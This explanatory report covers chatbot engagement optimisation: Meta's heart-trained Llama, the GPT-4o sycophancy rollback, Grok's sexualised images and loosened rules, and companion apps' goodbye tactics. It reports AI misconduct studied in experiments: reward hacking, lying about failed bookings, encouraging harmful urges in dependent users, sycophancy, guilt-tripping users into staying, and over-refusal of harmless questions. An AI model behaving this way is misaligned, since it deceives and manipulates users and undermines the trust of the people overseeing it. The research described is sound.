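Meta's 2025 experiment came closer to fully training on approval because it changed the chatbot's weights. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three earned rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also earned them for predicted hearts, with a weight of 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. In a live A/B test with at least a million messages per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the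 moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were proper, because few people give a heart to a refusal.

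Oddly, the chatbot started saying goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the aggressive version, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. One user who typed gibberish got repeated farewells. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without delivering what the designers wanted.

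A chatbot that keeps trying to end conversations is roughly the opposite of what critics of engagement optimisation fear. Rewarding hearts can have different effects from rewarding longer conversations, even though both look like measures of approval. Meta did consider retention when it chose hearts. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and a difference of ten percentage points was associated with 8% higher odds. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have given more hearts. The paper doesn't report how the trained versions affected retention, and it includes no test of sycophancy.

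### Simulated users who want validation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on real addicts to see whether it learns to encourage them. Another language model played the users and supplied the feedback, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on it in repeated rounds. The chatbots they trained are now outdated, and most were a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

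In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users rated it poorly when it mentioned the error, and it soon began telling them the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist about an urge to drink, steal or hurt someone. They rated it highly when it encouraged the urge, and it learned to do so.

Most people wouldn't reward that kind of answer, so the researchers cut the share of users who rewarded it to 2% and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) quotes the chatbot telling Pedro, a fictional former addict, to take "a small hit of meth to get through this week". Micah Carroll, one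 of the study's lead authors, told the Post that the chatbot advised this only when its memory showed that Pedro depended on its guidance.

Neither remedy solved the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

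Williams and colleagues simulated users who reward harmful replies. Their experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify such people if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them, but it can't show how many exist. Often nothing in the conversation distinguishes them, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of their simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from none to half. The reward was the simulated user's emotional reaction.

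The researchers tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. After training without validation-seekers, the figure stayed about the same. Each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised it by three to four points. The model still distinguished between people who were at fault and people who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more often. Asking for honesty barely helped. Endorsement rose by 11 points for people at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

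When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it again targeted users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of those who were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with everyone else. A chatbot that knows little about its users may therefore flatter everyone slightly more, while one with a long memory could flatter a few people a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also checked six publicly released models trained for empathy by other teams. Five endorsed people at fault more than their starting models did, even when those people asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted this result for two of the models, but one of those two did not clearly show it.

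Simulated users aren't reliable for estimating the size of any of these effects. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with simulations of them and found that the people were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. In real conversations, sycophancy also tended to escalate on both sides, whereas chatbots became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so.

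### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company made it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For this update, it tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, with changes that included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

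The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to the investigation, engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, narrowed them down to a handful, and tried these on a sample of users in A/B tests. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

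HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. HH did well on the company's automatic evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on users' apparent approval over the testers' impressions.

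OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints followed almost immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

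In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In its fuller account of 2 May, it committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to testers' impressions. It would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

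These changes were sensible, but long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval. If OpenAI measures it by whether people return, keeping the promise would be close to optimising for retention.

### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts disagree most about what OpenAI knew before the release. The company writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem but didn't record it in a formal review.

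The accounts also describe the A/B tests differently. OpenAI says such tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", among other things, and says only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The Times also mentions the daily return rate, which had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT by that spring.

The newspaper attributes the sycophancy to a single cause, too much weight in training on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

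OpenAI describes the version it restored, a March update known as GG, as having "more balanced responses". But GG was among the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The Times reports that the company kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a fairly sycophantic model.

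In a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data this way before, despite collecting it for years. He may have overstated how new this was, since OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first statement as part of how it normally teaches its models.

The episode is strong evidence that a company can make a popular chatbot much more sycophantic while trying to give users what they like. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal in particular was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things together and neither of its statements reports a test that removed only that signal. OpenAI also does not say that it trained the model on time spent or return visits. If the four employees are right, the company used return rates later, when it chose among finished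 versions. That is still engagement optimisation. Choosing one of a handful of models works much like choosing one of four replies at Chai, because the company keeps all the qualities of the winning option, including ones that nobody intended to select.

### How current models score

Sycophancy test results now vary widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. The models did so at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Claude models near the low end. Ordinary use would produce far lower rates, because every message in the test was designed to elicit sycophancy. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o to the newest tested, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced.

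The models gave in more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (about 34% of the time on average) than when the user seemed open to it (14%).

Measured rates of sycophancy vary widely between tests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency-care patients who pressed for treatment that medical guidelines advise against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, despite instructions to be empathetic. Because the tests differ as well as the models, these results can't show how much sycophancy has fallen since 2025.

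Low scores also call for some caution, since standard tests missed the changes that Williams's and Zhang's teams had produced. A test that begins with a blank conversation may miss what happens once a chatbot has information about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, all 14 models gave in more often, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

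## Company records: growth targets and loosened rules

Training on users' ratings could produce a flattering chatbot without OpenAI's staff wanting one. But someone has to decide what a chatbot may do with sexual or abusive material, and that decision can leave evidence, such as a memo or a colleague's memory of the meeting.

A growth target alone is weak evidence that a company loosened its rules to gain users. Almost every company has growth targets, and chatbot makers revise their rules often, so a new target and a looser rule will sometimes coincide by chance. Evidence that someone in charge chose a looser rule because it would bring in users would be much stronger. No memo that has become public from xAI, Meta or OpenAI explicitly records that reasoning, though people who worked at xAI and Meta have described something close to it.

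### xAI and the push to make Grok popular

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops Grok and owns X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Musk left his post in the US government in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. In meeting after meeting he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. Two people told the reporters about the measure. It is a risky number to steer by, since Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how time spent can rise while users benefit less.

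xAI changed its handling of sexual material in the same months. It had originally told people on several teams to skip such material when reviewing data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that advice, two people told the Post. One employee said that a team working on Grok's hearing of speech regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations. xAI had also asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing content. The waiver alone would mean little, because a company that wants its chatbot to refuse such requests also needs people to look at examples. But a manager said that the team was training Grok to take part.

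In July 2025 xAI released Ani, an AI companion with a flirtatious, anime-style avatar. The Post obtained Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. They include "You have an extremely jealous personality, you are possessive of the user". The instructions for xAI's other companions are more explicit about holding attention. One is to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another is to bring up a question or a story if the conversation stalls. xAI also gave its companions relationship levels, push notifications and "streaks" that unlock special clothing, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

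The instructions are the best evidence about xAI because they don't depend on anyone's memory. A character's jealousy may simply be characterisation, since people also enjoy jealous characters in novels, but an instruction to leave users wanting more is harder to explain that way. The code doesn't show who wrote these lines or whether they made anyone stay longer.

For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had only two or three members, two people told the Post, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team worked on major dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size has limited bearing on sexual content. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. At X, safety staff repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The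 staff also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact.

Musk, xAI and X didn't respond to the Post's detailed questions. The evidence on motive comes from former employees, who told the Wall Street Journal that xAI meant its suggestive features to spur engagement, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers*. Growth may not have been the only reason. Musk had presented Grok since its launch as edgy and less "woke" than its rivals, and he has a long record of sexual jokes in his companies' marketing. He might have allowed this material even if he hadn't expected it to attract users.

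SpaceX gives its own reason for Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode in its *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It writes that the modes give users "greater flexibility and control". It also warns investors that they could lead to non-consensual images, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers, and that regulators have already shut it out of certain markets. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning isn't an admission that the modes do harm, but it does show that SpaceX had considered these risks and kept the modes anyway.

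### The images on X

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, The Independent reports. Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image and publish it somewhere else. With Grok, they only had to reply publicly to a stranger's photograph. X's filters did little to prevent this, because they detected abusive images of children mainly by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which wouldn't contain a newly altered picture.

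Use was fairly modest until 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days and used an AI tool to identify sexualised images. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which scales up to 3 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

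With a sample this large, chance could move the 65% by less than a percentage point. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so chance could put it about a fifth too high or too low. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than these sampling errors. It covered photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as people in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the requests behind the images. The 3 million total therefore includes images of people who never existed and may include pictures users requested of themselves, so it is an estimate of sexualised images rather than non-consensual ones.

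Conger and colleagues made a narrower count for the New York Times. They ran 525,000 images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a separate collection of more than 20,000 images, of which 53% showed people in minimal attire. Women made up 81% of those people, or roughly 43% of all the images, which is close to the Times' figure.

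Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so its count of children doesn't contradict his statement about nakedness. X didn't respond to the Times' request for comment, but said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Around 9 January, it limited image generation on X to paying users, which critics called charging for abuse. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. These limits didn't at first cover the separate Grok app and website.

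They also didn't end the problem on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in about 51,000, and they could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model picked out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised image of a real person and get one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

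The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't show how much X's limits reduced the abuse, because the two figures count different things. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked to sexualise a real person, while CCDH counted any revealing picture, whatever the request. Some pictures had also disappeared before the researchers could examine them, and X may have removed some of these for breaking its rules. Fontana and colleagues did find that Grok kept fulfilling such requests weeks after X said it had stopped them. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so acting against a few accounts could have prevented a good deal of the abuse.

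In June 2026 WIRED found sexualised fakes of famous women among public creations made with xAI's image generator, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links the reporters had found.

### How much of Grok's use is sexual

The image scandal concerned public posts, but much of Grok's use is private. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes a June 2026 article in The Information in which two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or similar activity. Herald Business, summarising the same article, adds that users also sent pornographic requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper.

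Two people's estimate is weak evidence for such a large claim. They may have seen the company's usage records, or they may have been generalising from the conversations they saw at work. "Traffic" could mean visits, messages or computing power, and the estimate would differ a lot depending on which they meant. A short video takes far more computing power than a page of text, so a small group generating videos all day could use most of the computing power while making up a tiny share of users.

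Grok made an image in only about 2.5% of the public conversations on X that Fontana and colleagues collected. If the employees are right, most of the sexual use must happen in private, through the app, the website or the access that xAI sells to developers. Grok's business would then look more like a companion app's than its place on a social network suggests.

### Meta's moderation cuts and its chatbot rules

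On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and lifting several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. It also planned to limit automatic searches to serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and to wait for users to report less serious ones. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, justified the changes by the number of mistaken removals. Meta had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and he estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" under the new rules.

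Meta had rules for its chatbots' output that were separate from content moderation. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the internal document that contained them, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the chatbots. Under the standards, a chatbot could have a romantic or sensual conversation with a child but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The document included a note that acceptable replies weren't necessarily ideal.

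Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. It's hard to see how such an error got past so many reviewers, but the document doesn't show why anyone wrote the passages or how often chatbots did what the passages allowed.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about introducing companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on that. When the Wall Street Journal published a similar account in April 2025, the company denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

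Internal Meta documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court, made public in January 2026, support part of this. In a summary of a February 2024 meeting, a Meta employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted chatbot rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and wanted Meta to explain them in terms of choice and non-censorship. According to the summary, he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The summary is an employee's account of Zuckerberg's views, not his own words, and the principle it records is adults' freedom rather than growth.

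No published evidence shows that the moderation cuts of January 2025 led to the chatbot rules, or that one decision produced both, so any such link is an inference. Zuckerberg led Meta during both changes and defended both as a correction of too much caution. But the reported pressure over chatbots dates from 2024, so the moderation cuts can't have started it. The January announcement is more closely connected to how Meta's models handle politics. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that they declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version. That change fits the aims of the announcement fairly well, but it doesn't concern romance or children.

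Meta tightened its rules for teenagers after the Reuters report. At the end of August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide or have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, and that it would limit which characters they could use. In October it announced controls to let parents turn off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

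### OpenAI's "Code Orange" and its adult mode

OpenAI's ban on erotic material goes back to Replika, a companion app that used one of OpenAI's language models in 2020. Many people had sexual conversations with their Replika companions. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff thought that supplying Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

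OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, in May 2024. In it, the company wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual and other adult material in age-appropriate settings.

OpenAI set the growth target months after the failed GPT-4o update. In August 2025, the company made the less flattering GPT-5 its default model, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was under "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times.

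The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, had since mitigated the serious problems, and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier or quirkier personality for the chatbot.

Turley's memo is probably the clearest growth target to emerge from any of these companies, and in it Turley names the safer model as part of the problem. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the memo proposed erotica as a remedy, and OpenAI had been considering adult material for well over a year before it was sent. Pressure to grow may have sped up the plan, but the pressure OpenAI was under that month can't have been the source of the idea.

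OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said it watches whether people return, because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is true of a programmer who returns because the code works, but a count of daily active users also includes people who have tried to stop and can't.

OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026, five months after announcing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), from the news agency AFP, reports that the company said the plan was on hold indefinitely. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), for which OpenAI didn't respond to questions, attributes the retreat to worries among investors and staff. The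 images from Grok had alarmed investors in particular.

The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have given around 12 million of them access.

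Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article, reported that in September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied. A company with an explicit target for daily users had held back a feature it had good reason to think would be popular. The restraints that economic models predict, such as legal risk and reputation, worked in this case, partly because a competitor had just shown investors what could go wrong.

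### How far to trust leaks and unnamed staff

Leaked documents are good evidence of what a company wrote. Meta confirmed that its standards were real and the Post verified xAI's code, so neither depends on a source's honesty. But a document can be out of date, or staff may have ignored it. Leaks are also selective. Employees are far more likely to leak a growth memo that angers them than a memo that turns down a profitable feature because it might hurt people.

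Unnamed employees are useful when they describe something they could see directly. The four people who told the Times about Code Orange could read the message on their own screens, and OpenAI could easily correct any mistakes about its contents. The estimate of Grok's sexual traffic is weaker because it may involve guesswork. People usually ask for anonymity because they reasonably fear losing their jobs, but readers then can't judge their position or grievances. Two sources may also be repeating what they heard from the same colleague.

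Motive is the hardest thing to establish from witness accounts. An honest witness can report that Zuckerberg complained about boring chatbots without knowing whether Meta would have relaxed the rules anyway. A company's silence isn't evidence of motive either, since lawyers often advise against answering such questions whether or not the story is true.

### Did looser rules bring in users?

Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same part of December, according to figures the Post cites from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites estimates from another firm, Apptopia, that Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. A general holiday rush to try apps would have helped Grok's rivals too, so it wouldn't easily explain a rise in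 Grok's share.

The permissive rules came at the same time as a new feature, Musk's posts about it and headlines around the world, and any of these could have led people to download the app. The restrictions on X may even have increased downloads, because once X limited image generation to paying users, people who wanted free images had a reason to get the separate Grok app. More than half of the 19 days fall after that change.

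X's own figures are no easier to interpret. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote on 6 January that engagement had surged over four days to the highest level in the company's history. He didn't mention the images. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and that alone would have made X unusually busy.

Most of Grok's growth came before the scandal. Its share of US daily users was 1.6% in January 2025 and rose by more than ten percentage points by December, or nearly one point a month. It rose another 3.2 points the following January, about three times that pace. The earlier growth overlapped with Ani and xAI's relaxed training rules, but also with new versions of Grok that were better at ordinary tasks.

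Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Social Media Today summarises. This could be because people had come for images that X then restricted, or only because the publicity had died down. April's total is roughly 280,000 a day, well below the roughly 500,000 that Apptopia estimated for late December. The two figures come from different firms and may not be comparable. If they are, Grok lost more downloads than the scandal had brought it, and something besides the restrictions must have been putting people off.

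Downloads also don't measure how much people use an app afterwards. Apptopia estimates that the heaviest tenth of Grok's users went from an average of about 58 minutes a day to nearly two hours, and that fewer of them left. This may not show stronger attachment, because the heaviest tenth isn't a fixed group. If many casual users leave, the heaviest tenth of those who remain is a smaller and keener group, so its average rises even if nobody uses the app more. Raw Story, citing the Journal, reports that the strategy of attracting people with suggestive features never worked out.

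xAI could settle the question with an A/B test that gave some adults stricter rules and changed nothing else. Outsiders could get part of the way by comparing countries, because X said that it would block some images only where they are illegal. If downloads fell more in those countries than elsewhere, the rules would be a likelier cause than fading publicity. For now, it's reasonable to believe that looser rules brought Grok some users in January, but nobody outside the company can say how many or whether they stayed.

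### The case for looser rules

Companies may have good reasons to relax their rules, even if growth is also a motive. Erotic novels are legal and sell well, and an adult who asks a chatbot for an erotic story about invented characters exposes nobody else to it. Some OpenAI employees defended Replika on these grounds years before the company had ChatGPT to promote. About one in five American adults has chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University figure cited by Axios. Many of them presumably wanted to and would object if a software company decided they shouldn't.

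Strict rules also do some harm, because a model that has learned to avoid a subject often refuses reasonable questions about it. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with 250 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has frozen. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of them outright. That model is long obsolete, but the same kind of mistake can still leave a teenager without an answer about contraception or deny a novelist help writing about an abusive marriage. Refusals rarely show up in a company's safety statistics, so the harm they do is easy to underestimate.

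Free expression is a separate argument for loosening content rules. When more than a billion people use chatbots to write and to look things up, a handful of companies can narrow what much of the world reads by deciding which subjects are too sensitive. This is a good reason to let chatbots discuss politics, religion and sex frankly, but not to let them flatter people or tell them they mustn't leave, because nobody's freedom to speak or read depends on that.

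Banning adult material from the large chatbots also won't end demand for it. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she expects smaller specialised companies to take over the market. If they have fewer safety staff and weaker age checks than OpenAI, its retreat could leave some users worse off. But ChatGPT reaches so many people, including children, that an adult mode there would create new customers as well as serve existing ones.

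None of these arguments applies to pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them. When a user asks Grok to undress a stranger, only the user has chosen it. A company can in principle allow fiction and forbid such pictures, though enforcement gets harder as the rules loosen. A filter that blocks all nudity works without determining whether the person in a picture is real, adult and willing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, warns in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that companies without a hard line face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

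Letting adults choose also requires the company to know who is an adult. OpenAI could have reduced its 12% error rate by treating everyone as a child unless there was strong evidence of their age, but it would have refused more adults. It could instead have required an identity document from everyone who wanted the adult mode. That would have stopped most teenagers, but users would have had to link their legal names to their sexual fantasies and trust the company never to lose the records.

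## Tests of products from outside

Outsiders can't run A/B tests on Replika or Grok, but they can open an account and record what the product does. The most thorough work of this kind is on what happens when a user tries to leave.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many people tell a chatbot that they are leaving, though they don't have to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations with three chatbots for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These phrases appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of the long conversations on some of them. A company that earns money from use can treat a goodbye as a sign that the user is about to stop.

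The researchers then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and announced that it was leaving with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and read each reply. They judged the reply manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It never happened on Flourish, a wellness app. The average for the first five is 37.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts.)

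De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21% the companion implied that leaving would hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and in 20% it pressed the user with questions. In 16% it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie or "one more thing" to say. In 13% it acted as if the user needed its permission to leave, for instance by grabbing them by the arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Some replies combined two tactics.

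A reply like "You're leaving already?" could be ordinary politeness, particularly after four messages. With all replies of that kind excluded, about a quarter of all goodbyes on the five apps still received a reply that used one of the other tactics.

The audit can't show why the companions behave this way. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A character that grabs the user's arm may be following a description of a villain that someone wrote for fun. The behavior could also come from a company's instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from the human dialogue that models learn from. De Freitas and colleagues leave this open. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because the three apps that showed ads at the time, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, had the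 two highest rates and the lowest rate of the five. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, is only one app, but it shows that a companion can let users leave without trying to keep them.

The percentages also don't show how often users receive these replies. If people say goodbye in 12–23% of conversations and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, about 4–9% of conversations would contain one. This is a rough guess, since the two figures come from mostly different products, and people who have long conversations would receive such replies more often.

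### The baseline behind "14 times"

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. They had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally, wishing them a calm and peaceful day, or with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

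| Jessie's reply | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The last column comes from a later experiment with different people.)

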